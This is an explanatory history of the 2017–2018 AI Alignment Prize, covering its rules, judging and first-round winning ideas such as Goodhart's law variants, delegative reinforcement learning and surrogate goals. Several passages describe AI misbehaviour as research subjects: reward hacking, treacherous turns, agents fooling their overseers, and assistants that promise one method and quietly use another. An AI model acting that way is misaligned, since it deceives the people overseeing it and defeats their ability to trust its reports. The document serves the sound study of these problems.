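# The AI Alignment Prize of 2017–2018 and cash prizes for alignment write-ups

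## What the prize was, who ran it and how entries were judged

The AI Alignment Prize was a series of four writing contests that ran from November 2017 to December 2018. Its subject was AI alignment, the problem of making future AI systems, especially ones more capable than people, pursue what people want. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, paid for the prize, and Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev ran it. Over the four rounds, they awarded $60,000 for new ideas posted publicly. Many winning pieces were conceptual or mathematical, and a good number were ordinary blog posts. Authors posted and discussed most entries on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, and the Alignment Forum, a linked site for alignment research.

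### Alignment research in 2017

Very few people had a paid job in alignment when the prize began. According to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), nearly all the work in 2014 came from the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which together spent $1.75 million. By 2016 more than 50 organizations had some program aimed at existential risk from machine superintelligence, and spending had reached about $6.6 million, but headcounts were still tiny. MIRI, the largest technical group, had seven research fellows at the end of 2016. Google DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, most of them new, and OpenAI and Google Brain had perhaps one each. The company figures are based on anecdotes about hiring.

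In a LessWrong thread, *How much funding and researchers were in AI and AI safety*, one participant reported counting 37 researchers focused on safety in September 2018, midway through the prize's run, plus MIRI's staff and another 38 researchers who worked on safety part-time. Someone else in the thread estimated that around 10,000 people were advancing AI in general, give or take a factor of ten. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) reports about 600 full-time equivalents in technical safety work, and 1,100 including policy and other non-technical work.

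In so small a field, one institute's program carried a lot of weight. MIRI worked mainly on agent foundations: mathematical and philosophical research on what an agent is and how it should reason, decide and trust other agents. The reasoning behind it was that nobody yet knew how a smarter-than-human system would be built, so researchers should first develop the concepts that any such design would need. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, set out the program. Its largest part covers four problems:

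- realistic world-models: how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself;
- decision theory: what makes one choice better than another, including when others can predict the choice;
- logical uncertainty: how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that one has not had time to check;
- Vingean reflection: how an agent can trust a smarter successor whose actions it cannot foresee in detail.

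Shorter parts of the agenda deal with designs that tolerate errors and with how to specify values. Much of this work models an agent as having a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes, and trying to get the highest score. MIRI adopted the name "agent foundations" in July 2016, in an update to its *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), to distinguish the program from a second one it was starting.

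Christiano, by contrast, wanted methods that would work with machine learning as it already existed, especially reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by giving it numerical reward for what it does. He favored iterated amplification, in which many copies of a moderately capable AI work together and their joint output trains a more capable one. The two camps talked to each other constantly. In 2017 MIRI ran a workshop on Christiano's agenda and another on agent foundations (MIRI, *2017 in review*, 2018). That year it also hired Abram Demski, who later shared a first prize in the contest's last round.

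Neither of the men who ran the prize held a post at any of these places. Mowshowitz was a blogger and former professional player of the card game Magic: The Gathering, and Slepnev was a regular on LessWrong, where he wrote as cousin_it. They stressed in the announcement that no organization backed the prize. When a reader later asked about donating to it through MIRI for the tax advantage, the reply was that it was "just us".

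### Paying for new work or honoring good work

An inducement prize is meant to produce counterfactual work, which is work that its author would not have done, or would not have done so soon, without the prize. The sponsor describes what is wanted and pays whoever delivers it. A recognition prize, such as a Nobel Prize, honors the best work whether or not the prize caused it. If a salaried researcher finishes a paper on schedule and then wins $5,000 for it, the prize recognized the work but did not induce it. The prize may still have done some good by showing other people that such papers are worth writing.

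Mowshowitz and Slepnev announced the prize "to encourage more and better work" on a problem they considered under-studied. At least one first-round entrant wrote that the competition got him to refine and write up an idea he had had for several months. Another reader asked whether he should enter, since alignment was already his job and it might be better to leave room for newcomers. The organizers told him that they did not want to exclude experts and urged him to submit, and none of the four rounds had a rule about whether the prize had to have prompted the work.

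### The first-round rules

In *Announcing the AI Alignment Prize*, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2017) promised a prize pool of $5,000 for the round. Between one and five winners would share it, with at least $2,500 for first place, at least $1,000 for second and at least $500 for anyone else. AI Impacts had roughly estimated that one industry safety researcher cost $300,000 a year, about sixty times the whole pool.

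An entry had to contain novel ideas about alignment and first appear online between November 3 and December 31, 2017. A posted Google document counted as publication. Entries could be any length, because "Important ideas can be short!", as the organizers wrote. Authors entered by leaving a link in the comments under the announcement or by sending an email.

The remaining rules came from answers to readers' questions in the comments. Teams could enter. One person could submit several ideas, preferably as a single package, but could win only once. An expansion of an older post qualified, as did a paper arguing that alignment was a smaller problem than people thought, even if the argument didn't help solve it. Slepnev and Mowshowitz preferred self-contained pieces, because an entry that relied on many links to its author's earlier writing would be hard to judge. When a contestant wanted to keep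 improving an essay after the deadline, they asked for a copy that would not change, in fairness to the other contestants.

The prize was open to technical and philosophical work, and to strategic work on related social, economic or political questions. The organizers excluded general AI research. They also excluded research on the dangers of existing machine-learning systems unless it was relevant to future systems smarter than people, though they said those dangers were understudied too.

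Judging was openly subjective, with no published scoring scheme. Mowshowitz and Slepnev organized the prize and judged the entries, and Christiano had the final say. For guidance on what would win, entrants had the short description in the announcement and a link to a document by Christiano.

### Christiano's list of topics

Christiano's *AI alignment topics* predates the contest, or at least was not written with it in mind. He refers throughout to "this funding" and to projects he might support, as one would in a call for grant applications. He wanted work that would advance alignment more than it advanced AI in general, and he expected the money to go to topics outside the usual research paradigms or to people with unusual backgrounds. He listed twenty items and described the list as far from exhaustive.

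Several problems concern how to supervise a learning system. Informed oversight is the problem of training an AI both to act and to give an overseer the information needed to evaluate the action. Amplification is the problem of finding a process that turns "pretty good, pretty smart" AIs into one better, smarter AI. In semi-supervised reinforcement learning, Christiano asked how few reward labels a system needs. He also wanted worst-case guarantees for learning systems, and ways to inspect large models that would keep working as the models grew.

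In the item he called the cognitive principal-agent problem, an agent maximizes its principal's verdict on how well it did its job, and the question is what the principal must be like for this to end well. The danger is that a measure optimized as a stand-in for a goal tends to stop tracking the goal (Goodhart's law), so the agent may find it easier to fool the principal than to do the job.

Another group of items is about working out what people want. Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goals from its behavior, and Christiano asked how to test such methods on agents whose values the tester already knows. His "easy goal inference problem" assumes that the researcher has unlimited time and perfect knowledge of how humans behave, and asks whether there is then a reasonable way to infer "what a human wants". The problem is harder than its name suggests, because people make mistakes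 and a full record of their behavior does not show which actions were mistakes.

Some of the twenty clearly belong to agent foundations. One is benign induction, which starts from Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that weighs every computer program that could have produced the data so far. Some of those programs are pathological, and Christiano wanted either a formal method that avoids them or a clear explanation of why they would do no harm. Another is to find tools for reasoning about how goal-directed optimization arises inside AI systems. A third, which he called "murky", is to work out which processes are strong enough that they can be said to have values.

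Both camps are interested in corrigibility, an AI system's disposition to accept correction and shutdown by its operators. One of the six papers supporting MIRI's agenda is about it. Christiano asked whether a system that starts out corrigible would tend to move toward acceptable outcomes, so that its makers would not need to get everything right at the start. "Going for the throat", which also borrows from agent foundations, means designing an aligned AI while taking AI capabilities as given. The designer may even assume a hypercomputer, an imaginary machine that can compute what no real one can. The remaining items include requests for arguments, such as new ways alignment could fail or more precise reasons why particular approaches cannot work.

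The judges did not limit prizes to topics on the list. It omits decision theory, a central topic of agent foundations. Caspar Oesterheld pointed this out when he entered two pieces on decision theory, adding that it didn't hurt to try, and he was among the first round's winners. The list also omits impact measures, which are penalties that discourage an agent from changing the world more than its task requires, but work on them won money in the third and fourth rounds.

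### Feedback and publicity

Mowshowitz and Slepnev offered to comment on drafts before the deadline. This was generous for a small contest, and it took up a good deal of their correspondence. One newcomer, who had started from MIRI's corrigibility paper after hearing it recommended in a talk, sent a draft in the first week to ask whether he was on the right track, and they replied by email. Scott Garrabrant, a MIRI researcher, received public advice that the easiest way to improve his post was to add simple real-world examples to each section. He added them after the deadline and disclosed that he had done so.

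Finding entrants was harder. The organizers asked readers how to spread the word. One reader suggested listing existing articles, as varied as possible, that would have made a shortlist, so that people could see what the judges wanted. Another thought the effort of getting started would put people off, and proposed an easy first step in which potential entrants would register their interest and then get reminders. The same reader had missed the link to Christiano's topics on his first reading. He also worried that amateurs would have little chance of adding anything useful if professionals were competing, a concern that came up again at the end of the prize.

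Entrants who wanted to win also had a reason to withhold good ideas until the last week, because late entrants could borrow from earlier entries. This was bad for the conversation the prize was supposed to start. The reader who noticed this wanted Christiano to promise credit to an author whose entry others had built on, but the later rules contain no such promise.

When the organizers announced the results of the second, third and fourth rounds, they gave the number of entries but named only the winners. Many entries are still linked in the comments, but authors could also enter by email, so those links may not include every entry. MIRI's *January 2018 newsletter* (2018) put several of the winners at the top of its research news.

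In a reminder posted during the second round, Mowshowitz complained that people see papers in official journals as scientific progress and blog posts as people having fun. He wrote that many of the best ideas come from people writing on their own platforms, and that raising the "prestige and status" of such writing was one of the prize's key goals. This goal fits a recognition prize better than an inducement prize, because a blog post singled out by an expert gains just as much standing if the author would have written it anyway.

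### How the rules changed

The prize pool and the minimum first prize both doubled after the first round. The organizers could pay more than these amounts. The other changes were small, but two of them affected who could sensibly enter.

| Round | Publication window | Minimum pool | Minimum first prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | November 3 to December 31, 2017 | $5,000 | $2,500 |
| 2 | January 15 to March 31, 2018 | $10,000 | $5,000 |
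| 3 | January 1 to June 30, 2018 | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| 4 | July 15 to December 31, 2018 | $10,000 | $5,000 |

In mid-April, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) opened the third round to anything posted since the start of the year that its author had not already submitted, so the entry period overlapped with the second round's. An author could therefore win with a post finished before the round opened. This kept good work from being missed between deadlines, but it also moved the prize further from encouraging new work.

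For the fourth round, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) allowed five and a half months, because the number of entries had fallen and they suspected that two and a half months was too short. They also limited each participant to one entry, which could have several parts. Until then, people had been sending lists of posts on unrelated topics. Mowshowitz and Slepnev also said they would try to give feedback on every early entry, whereas in the previous round they had warned that they might have to give less if they received many entries.

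### Slepnev on black boxes

On January 18, 2018, three days after the first results, Slepnev posted a short essay on LessWrong telling alignment researchers to beware of black boxes. A black box here is a component that a designer describes by what it does, without knowing how it works inside. Slepnev wrote that he had sent contestants many emails with feedback, some of which led to exciting exchanges, but that he had mostly repeated this advice with small variations.

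He compared alignment to building a bridge across a river. On the near bank are mathematics, physics and computer science, which people understand well enough to build with. On the far bank they can see desire, empathy, comprehension and respect. These look like building blocks too, because they are familiar to everyone, but nobody knows how they work inside. They would be very useful for building the bridge, but the builder can't reach them until it is finished.

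Slepnev did not single out any entry, but *Raising Moral AI*, which a contestant pasted into the first-round thread, shows the mistake clearly. It proposed filling a virtual world with agents about as intelligent as people and letting them experience loss, suffering and happiness. Observers would watch the agents over long periods, choose those that were safest to others, ideally "someone on the level of Gandhi", and bring them into the real world. The difficulty is in choosing, because the observers have to infer goodness from conduct, with no account of what goodness consists of inside the agent. An agent might behave well because its neighbors are as strong as it is and would hit back. In the real world it may be stronger than anyone and no longer have that reason, and the observers' records would not have warned them.

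Slepnev argued that a neural network trained to imitate human values from examples, so that nobody would have to understand them, could pass many tests and still be wrong. He mentioned adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a network misreads them badly, and treacherous turns, in which an AI behaves well until it is powerful enough to stop doing so. Builders need to know that a system does the right thing for the right reasons, which requires looking inside it. He credited this point to Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, who had made it a decade earlier.

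Commenters objected that this would rule out a normal way of working, in which people break a hard problem into parts and treat each part as a box for the time being, to find out which questions they can answer. A contestant whose own entry had sketched a software design developed the argument. A software architect, he argued, starts with vaguely specified components and fills them in later. Calling a component vague at that stage is no criticism, because all of them are. Only someone who had sketched the whole system could say whether solving adversarial examples would make a safe AI possible and, if not, what else would be missing. He considered it progress if a sketch turned one impossible problem into several extremely difficult ones. He added that a contest suited such sketches, since journals already publish work that starts from the parts.

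Slepnev disagreed with the comparison and replied that alignment is closer to fundamental science, where understanding comes step by step. He had read the contestant's entry carefully and judged it by whether it advanced his understanding of alignment. The opening did so in several steps, but the many pages of design after it did not. He wrote that perhaps the organizers should tell people to push the frontier forward by one inch instead of trying to solve all of alignment at once.

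The contestant has a point about how engineers work, but a sketch helps only if someone can tell whether its boxes are easier to fill in than the original problem is to solve. In *Raising Moral AI*, the box marked "choose the good ones" is about as hard as alignment itself. Two other commenters made a more useful distinction. A builder who can't read what a trained network has learned may still have a proof about the learning process, or strong arguments that the result will behave as intended, rather than having only its good behavior so far as grounds for trust. Christiano's own list depends on this distinction, because amplification uses whole AIs as parts, and another item asks for properties, such as "not evil", that would help researchers analyze a system built from simpler pieces. Slepnev agreed that such guarantees were possible but thought them very hard to get, and said that any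 progress would be welcome.

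## Round one, November 2017 to January 2018: Goodhart's law and five other winners

Mowshowitz and Slepnev received over 40 entries for the first round. On January 15, 2018, they named six winners and paid $15,000, three times what they had promised. Scott Garrabrant of MIRI won the first prize of $5,000 for *Goodhart Taxonomy*. Tobias Baumann, Vanessa Kosoy, John Maxwell, Alex Mennen and Caspar Oesterheld got $2,000 each.

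The judges explained each choice in a sentence or two. They liked Garrabrant's post because Goodhart's law is easy to grasp and applies to everyday life as much as to AI. The law was already well known, but they thought the post's new way of breaking it down was valuable.

### Garrabrant's four forms of Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical pattern usually breaks down when someone tries to use it for control, but he did not formalize the idea. Garrabrant's post described four mechanisms and illustrated them with height and basketball skill. He later said that the prize got him to finish it. Manheim and Garrabrant expanded the post into a paper, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (2018). They imagine a regulator who can't observe a goal directly and so selects states of the world by a proxy, for example by accepting every state that scores above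 some threshold.

Regressional Goodhart occurs because selecting on a proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. In the simplest model, the proxy is the goal plus noise, and a very high proxy score usually means that both the goal and the noise are high. For example, a coach who knows only the candidates' heights will do better by picking tall ones, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best player.

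If the goal and the noise are independent and normally distributed, both with mean zero, the expected goal is the proxy score multiplied by the goal's share of the total variance. With equal variances that share is one half, so a candidate who scores 4 has an expected true value of 2, and the other 2 is luck. If the noise has four times the variance of the goal, the share is one fifth and the expected true value is 0.8.

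Choosing from more candidates widens the gap between the top scorer's score and true value. Suppose the goal and the noise both have a standard deviation of 1. The top scorer out of 100 candidates has, on average, a score of about 3.5 and a true value of about 1.8. Out of 10,000 candidates, those averages rise to 5.4 and 2.7. The proxy then overstates the goal by 2.7 instead of 1.8, but the coach still gets a better player by looking at more people. Manheim and Garrabrant call this form the most fundamental because it affects every inexact measure. In this model, though, it does little harm beyond leading the coach to expect a better player than the one chosen.

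Goodhart's law can do more harm when large errors are more common than a normal distribution allows. Suppose a measure is exact except that one time in a thousand it adds 100 by mistake. The top scorer out of 100 candidates is usually the real best, with a true value that averages about 2.3. Out of 10,000, around ten candidates will have the error and one of them will almost certainly come first, with a true value that averages about 1.5, so the wider search gives a worse result. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. When both have thin tails, meaning that extreme values are very rare, dependence between them does not change the nature of the effect. The paper also constructs a case with a heavy-tailed error in which over-optimization sets in.

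Extremal Goodhart happens when selection pushes the world into a region where the relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record, was 8 feet 11 inches tall because of a pituitary disorder, and he needed leg braces to walk. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways extremal Goodhart can happen. The first is that the regulator has learned too simple a model. Suppose the true goal is x − 0.01x², but the regulator has only seen values of x up to 10, where the second term is small and the goal is roughly x. If an optimizer pushes x to 50, the goal is only 25, and at 100 it is zero. The second is a change of regime. For example, a wind gauge may read low in winds stronger than it was built for, which changes the relationship between measured wind speed and damage at the top of the scale.

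Neither of these forms requires the regulator to do anything except select. In causal Goodhart, the regulator intervenes, and the intervention breaks the link. Someone who notices that basketball players are tall might take up basketball in order to grow. A builder who uses a model of wind speeds to place windmills will find, after building enough of them, that they have slowed the wind. The builder's model may have been perfectly correct. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three places to intervene:

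- on a shared cause of the proxy and the goal, as when a teacher trains general test-taking skills and scores on two tests stop predicting each other as well as before;
- on an intermediate step between the goal and the proxy, which raises the score and may leave the goal untouched;
- on the proxy itself, as when a teacher changes the grades.

The last form, adversarial Goodhart, involves another agent with different goals. Aspiring players who know that the coach selects on height can lie about their height. The paper's best-known example is the story, possibly untrue, that British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people responded by breeding them. The regulator's incentive created that problem, but an agent can also exploit a selection rule that offers it no reward. For example, the regulator's proxy might be its goal plus some quantity X that averages zero. An agent who knows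 this can act on a measure equal to its own goal multiplied by X. Over all possible states, this measure has no correlation with the agent's goal. But the regulator's rule favors states with high X, where the two are correlated, so the regulator does part of the agent's selecting.

Some LessWrong readers thought the adversarial category was too broad and didn't fit with the others, because it refers to agents while the rest refer to statistics. Another objection was that plain regression toward the mean isn't what people usually call Goodhart's law. The paper partly accepts both points. It describes other agents as producing Goodhart effects through the other three forms, and notes in a footnote that the categories do not match what Goodhart originally discussed. The adversarial label is still useful in practice, because a coach can reduce ordinary noise by measuring height more precisely,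 but a candidate in thick-soled shoes is looking for whatever the measurement misses.

### The taxonomy in later work on reward hacking

Most of the later uses are in research on reward hacking, where a trained system earns high reward in ways its designers did not want. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton ran a fairly direct test. They optimized language models against a learned reward model and used a larger reward model as a stand-in for human judgment. As optimization continued, the score from the larger model rose and then fell. They suspected that extremal Goodhart was the main cause of the fall. That fits the arithmetic above, since thin-tailed independent noise would slow the improvement without reversing it.

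The same distinction matters for how researchers define reward hacking. The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* uses the term only for optimization that moves a model toward outputs with high proxy reward while making the true reward worse. Under that definition, the coach who picks the tallest candidate and gets a fairly good player is an example of Goodhart's law but not of reward hacking.

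*The Compliance Gap* (2026) describes its theorem as a special case of regressional Goodhart, one of the four categories. The theorem concerns AI systems that promise to follow instructions about how to do a task and then do it differently. For example, an assistant may write "I will read each file individually" and then either open the files one by one or fetch them all with a single command. Nine human raters could not reliably tell which it had done from the text alone, so a reward based on the text gives the system no incentive to keep its promise. The fit with regressional Goodhart is a little loose. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model, selecting on the proxy helps because it still carries information about the goal, whereas selecting on the text cannot affect the behavior when both kinds of behavior produce identical text.

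*Goodhart Taxonomy* has also served as background for work on rules outside machine learning. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) examines language models trained by reinforcement learning in regulated settings, and finds that they can learn to exploit gaps in the regulations without being instructed to, because doing so earns reward. This resembles the taxonomy's cobra story, since in both cases an incentive encourages people or models to exploit a rule that does not quite capture what its makers intended.

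*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) credits the taxonomy with separating harmless drift in a proxy from optimization that actively seeks the gap between the proxy and the goal. But in a system where many AI agents do research and some component scores their results, the paper treats reward hacking as a property of the scoring component, whatever the agents intend. This is convenient for engineers, who can measure how far the scores depart from real quality. However, it leaves out whether anyone in the system is looking for the scoring errors, which the adversarial category was meant to address.

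The post's main legacy is a vocabulary that people working on quite different problems can share. Only some of the later work that uses it depends on the categories for its results.

### Kosoy's agent that asks for help

Vanessa Kosoy won for work on delegative reinforcement learning, in which an agent can hand some of its decisions to an advisor. Kosoy had set out the approach in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* on October 5, 2017, four weeks before the entry period began. The judges wrote that proving performance bounds for agents that learn goals from each other was obviously important for alignment.

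Kosoy (2019) later gave the fullest account in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*. In this version, the agent already knows which states are rewarding and has to learn how its actions lead from one state to another. Researchers judge such an agent by its regret, the difference between its expected score and that of the best possible policy in the same environment. They want to show that regret becomes small relative to the total score at stake when the agent has a long time to learn.

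No agent can manage that in every environment, and Kosoy shows why with an example that has two states and two actions. In the good state, action *a* keeps the agent where it is and earns 1 point per round. Action *b* sends it to a state where it earns 0 forever, which Kosoy calls a trap. A second environment is identical except that *a* and *b* are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can't safely experiment to find out, because whichever action it tries first leads to the trap in one of the two environments.

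Earlier theory mostly got around traps in one of two ways. Some results assume there are none. Others divide time into episodes and either reset the world after each one or ignore damage from mistakes made in earlier episodes. Agents built for such guarantees explore at random and eventually enter every trap they come across. That is acceptable in a video game, but not when the agent is controlling a spacecraft or performing surgery and no simulation is realistic enough to train it.

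On every round, Kosoy's agent can also delegate, in which case the advisor acts in its place and the agent sees what the advisor did and what happened next. The advisor has to be what Kosoy calls sane, meaning that it never takes an action that destroys long-term value and that, in every state, its probability of taking an action that is best in the long run is greater than some small ε.

In the two-state example, the agent needs to delegate only once. It knows that a sane advisor would never choose *a* in the environment where *a* leads to the trap, so once it sees the advisor choose *a*, it can rule that environment out and act alone from then on.

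The general algorithm starts with a finite list of hypotheses. Each one describes how the environment works and how the advisor behaves in it. The agent then does the following:

1. It draws one hypothesis at random, in proportion to how probable each now is, and adopts the best policy for that hypothesis for a fixed stretch of time.
2. Before every action, it checks the action against all the hypotheses still in play. If any of them implies that the advisor would never take this action here, the agent delegates.
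3. It updates its beliefs on everything it sees and discards hypotheses that have become very improbable.
4. If it discards the hypothesis it was following, it keeps to actions that every remaining hypothesis counts as safe until the stretch is over, and delegates when there are none.

Kosoy's agent uses the advisor to find out what is safe, then works out for itself what is best. Copying the advisor would not be good enough, because where every action is safe and ε is small enough, an advisor who acts completely at random still counts as sane. An agent that always delegated to that advisor would do no better than chance.

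The regret bound depends on a discount factor γ, which sets how much less the agent values each later round. The agent's planning horizon is roughly 1/(1 − γ) rounds. If scores run from 0 to 1, the bound is:

regret < C · (N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + A) · (t + 1))^(1/4) · (1 − γ)^(1/4)

Here N is the number of hypotheses, A is the number of available actions and C is a constant that Kosoy leaves unspecified. The quantity t measures how bad a non-fatal mistake can be, and is larger in environments that take a long time to settle down. Another post by Kosoy, *more precise regret bound for drl*, works out this dependence in terms of how quickly the effect of the environment's starting state fades.

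Regret shrinks slowly toward zero as the horizon grows. The horizon has to be 10,000 times longer for the bound to become ten times smaller. The number of delegations then grows only about tenfold, so the advisor does a shrinking share of the work. Doubling the number of hypotheses makes the bound nearly three times larger. With 1,000 hypotheses and the constant set to one, the bound excludes nothing until the horizon passes 10¹⁸ rounds, which is too long to be of use to an engineer. The theorem matters because it proves that an agent can learn in an environment with traps and still do nearly as well as possible.

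The result assumes that the numbers of states, actions and hypotheses are finite, that the agent always sees which state it is in, and that one of its hypotheses is exactly right. The designer must also fix the discount factor in advance. The most important assumption is that the advisor has zero probability of entering a trap, so a surgeon who makes a fatal error once in a million operations would not qualify. Kosoy also studied a version in which the advisor may have a small chance of error, as long as that chance approaches zero as the horizon grows.

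A reader asked where to find an advisor who understands enough to avoid every catastrophe. Kosoy answered that the conditions could instead refer to what the advisor believes. The guarantee would then be weaker, but building the agent would still be the best choice from the advisor's point of view. This seems a fair reply for tasks that people already know how to do safely. It is less reassuring when the agent can do things that no person has tried, because the advisor's beliefs about those may be wrong.

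MIRI's *New paper* (2019) describes two results that Kosoy left out of the paper. Under certain assumptions, the agent's reward and advice channels never become corrupted, and the advisor itself cannot bring that about. In a variant with a looser requirement on the advisor, the agent can mitigate catastrophes that the advisor could not mitigate alone. MIRI acknowledged that the models still relied on many unrealistic simplifying assumptions.

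Developers of language models usually keep a trained system near safe behavior by penalizing it for moving too far from a base model, which has only learned to predict text. *RL, but Don’t Do Anything I Wouldn’t Do* shows that this can fail with an advanced agent when the base model is a Bayesian prediction of what a trusted person would do. Kosoy's agent has an advantage here because it can call on the actual advisor when its hypotheses disagree, instead of relying on a prediction, but this requires the advisor to be available.

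### Oesterheld on markets and overseers

Caspar Oesterheld, of the Foundational Research Institute, asked which decision theory a system follows when nobody has deliberately built one into it. He entered a blog post about prediction markets and a draft paper about agents that work for an overseer's approval. The judges called his approach new and the results interesting.

Both entries use Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced in 1969. A player faces an open box with $1,000 in it and a closed box with either $1 million or nothing. The player may take the closed box alone or both boxes. Beforehand, a predictor that is right 90% of the time put the million in the closed box only if it expected the player to take that box alone.

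Under evidential decision theory, the player should choose the action that would be the best news. If the player takes only the closed box, the predictor probably foresaw it, and the expected payoff is 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000. If the player takes both boxes, the expected payoff is 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000, so the player should take only the closed box. Causal decision theory counts only what the action causes. The predictor has already filled the closed box or left it empty, so the player should take both boxes, which adds $1,000 whatever the chance that the million is there.

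Futarchy, a system of government invented by the economist Robin Hanson, uses conditional prediction markets to make decisions. For each option, traders buy and sell a contract that pays according to how well things turn out if that option is chosen. If the option isn't chosen, the market cancels the trades and returns the money. The decision-maker picks the option with the highest price.

Suppose such a market is used to decide Newcomb's problem. One contract pays whatever the player receives, on condition that the player takes one box. The million is there in 90% of the cases where the player does so, so the contract is worth $900,000. By the same reasoning, the contract for taking both boxes is worth $101,000. The market therefore chooses one box, as evidential decision theory recommends.

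A trader who believes in causal decision theory cannot profitably correct this. Suppose she puts the chance of a full box at one half, so she values taking one box at $500,000 and taking both at $501,000, and trades at those prices. She loses $400,000 on average if she sells the one-box contract and the player takes one box, or if she buys the two-box contract and the player takes both. Traders profit by predicting what will accompany a choice, even when the choice does not cause it.

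This may not be a defect in Newcomb's problem, since players who take one box do tend to end up richer, but it is more worrying in ordinary policy. *futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, a later essay that credits Oesterheld with the 2017 observation, describes a proposal to build a half-billion-dollar bronze bull in Times Square, which would slightly reduce national welfare. If traders believe that a country approves such things only when its economy is strong, the contract for approval will trade higher, and the country will build the bull. Even traders who know the bull is a waste of money would lose by betting against it.

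Hanson accepts that the bias exists but considers it rare when the market makes the decision or the decision-makers can trade. According to the essay, traders' shared beliefs about what approval signifies can produce the correlation even then. This argument shows that a market can settle on a bad policy, but it gives less reason to think that this would be the normal outcome, since traders who associated bronze bulls with desperate governments would produce the opposite result. The essay's real-world evidence is one set of conditional markets at Ford about possible car features. These showed a large optimism bias, but the cause is unclear because Ford may have canceled some of the markets instead of settling them.

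A common remedy is to make some decisions at random, which breaks the link between the choice and the circumstances. According to the essay, though, tossing a coin for 5% of decisions weakens the correlation by only 5%. An alternative is to pay out only on the random decisions and use the prices as advice for the rest, but this lets a bad contractor buy influence. If 1% of cases are random and officials follow the higher price in 80% of the others, a contractor who bids up its own price risks that money in 0.5% of cases and wins the contract in about 79%, so it could afford to put up roughly 160 times what the contract pays.

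The other entry became *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld 2019), which Oesterheld submitted to the philosophy journal *Synthese* two days after the prize results. An approval-directed agent tries to get the highest possible score from an overseer. Oesterheld intends this as a model of reinforcement learning, with the reward function as the overseer. The agent and the overseer each use a decision theory, the agent to choose the action that will earn the best score and the overseer to estimate how good that action is.

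Which of them governs depends on what the overseer sees. If the overseer counts the money after the boxes are open, the score depends only on the payoff, and how the overseer reasons about actions no longer matters. A causal agent will then take both boxes to get the extra $1,000, and an evidential agent will take one.

Now suppose that someone secretly invests the winnings in something the overseer values, and the overseer sees only which boxes the agent took, so it has to estimate the payoff from that choice. An overseer that uses evidential decision theory will score taking one box at $900,000 and taking both at $101,000. The agent wants the higher score, so it takes one box, even if it uses causal decision theory, because its choice causes the score. An overseer that uses causal decision theory would score taking both boxes $1,000 higher than taking one, and any agent would then take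 both.

Developers who want human overseers to settle questions of decision theory should have them give scores before they see the results. Those scores are less accurate because they are based on less information, so the agent may learn more slowly. If the overseer looks at both the action and the world, developers need to get both the agent's and the overseer's decision theories right.

Oesterheld proves this for single decisions, for an agent that has already learned a model of the world, and for the two extreme cases in which the overseer relies wholly on the action or wholly on the world. His causal diagrams also leave out the purely logical link between an agent and an exact copy of itself, though he expects the results to hold in that case too. The case matters because software is easy to copy, and he mentions copies as a reason AI systems may face Newcomb's problem more often than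 people do.

The paper left open which decision theory existing learning algorithms follow. In *Doing what has worked well in the past*, Oesterheld (2018) concluded that an agent that repeats whatever has gone well before behaves as evidential decision theory recommends. In Newcomb's problem, it would take one box because doing so had usually come with a million dollars. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, by Bell, Linsefors, Oesterheld and colleagues, studied algorithms that learn a value for each action while the environment responds to the agent's policy. If such an algorithm settles on a policy, every action in that policy must be the best one given that the agent follows the policy. In some environments no optimal policy meets this condition, so the algorithm cannot settle on an optimal policy, and sometimes it never settles on any policy.

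### Baumann's surrogate goals

Tobias Baumann, who also worked at the Foundational Research Institute, wrote about threats. Others can pressure an AI system by threatening to destroy something it cares about. Most threats work without anyone carrying them out, but some fail, and the damage from a failed threat between powerful systems could be enormous.

Baumann proposed giving the AI an extra goal that is pointless in itself, such as preventing the existence of a platinum sphere with a diameter of exactly 42.82 centimeters. The AI would treat such a sphere as being as bad as the harm its designers fear. Someone trying to extort money from the AI could then threaten to make a sphere. If negotiations failed and the extortionist carried out the threat, the result would be a platinum sphere instead of, say, thousands of deaths.

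The dimensions are deliberately odd so that nobody is likely to make that exact sphere for another reason, and the new goal should hardly ever affect the AI's normal work. The strength of the goal is hard to get right. If the AI gives in to threats about spheres less readily than to other threats, an extortionist will go back to threatening people, but if it gives in more readily, it will attract extortionists who would otherwise have left it alone. The extortionist also has to believe that the AI has this goal, which is hard to demonstrate when outsiders can't inspect the AI's workings.

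The judges called adding failsafes to an AI's utility function a promising idea and were glad to see it treated in more detail. Oesterheld later developed the idea with the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer in a 2021 paper on what they call safe Pareto improvements. In their setup, several parties send representatives to play a game for them, and may instruct the representatives to pursue somewhat different goals from the parties' own. Oesterheld and Conitzer ask whether the parties can, without guessing how the representatives will play, choose instructions that leave no party worse off than if the representatives had played the original game. They found examples where this is possible, but finding such instructions is computationally hard in general under some assumptions about how the representatives play.

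This addresses a weakness in Baumann's proposal, which is that an extortionist has no reason to go along with a surrogate goal that benefits only the target. If the instructions leave both sides no worse off, neither has a reason to refuse them.

### Mennen's two posts

Alex Mennen had no institutional affiliation. His first post was about how a reasoning system can make itself trustworthy to a weaker one. This is related to the MIRI problem of how an agent can trust a successor smarter than itself, but starts from the smarter agent's perspective.

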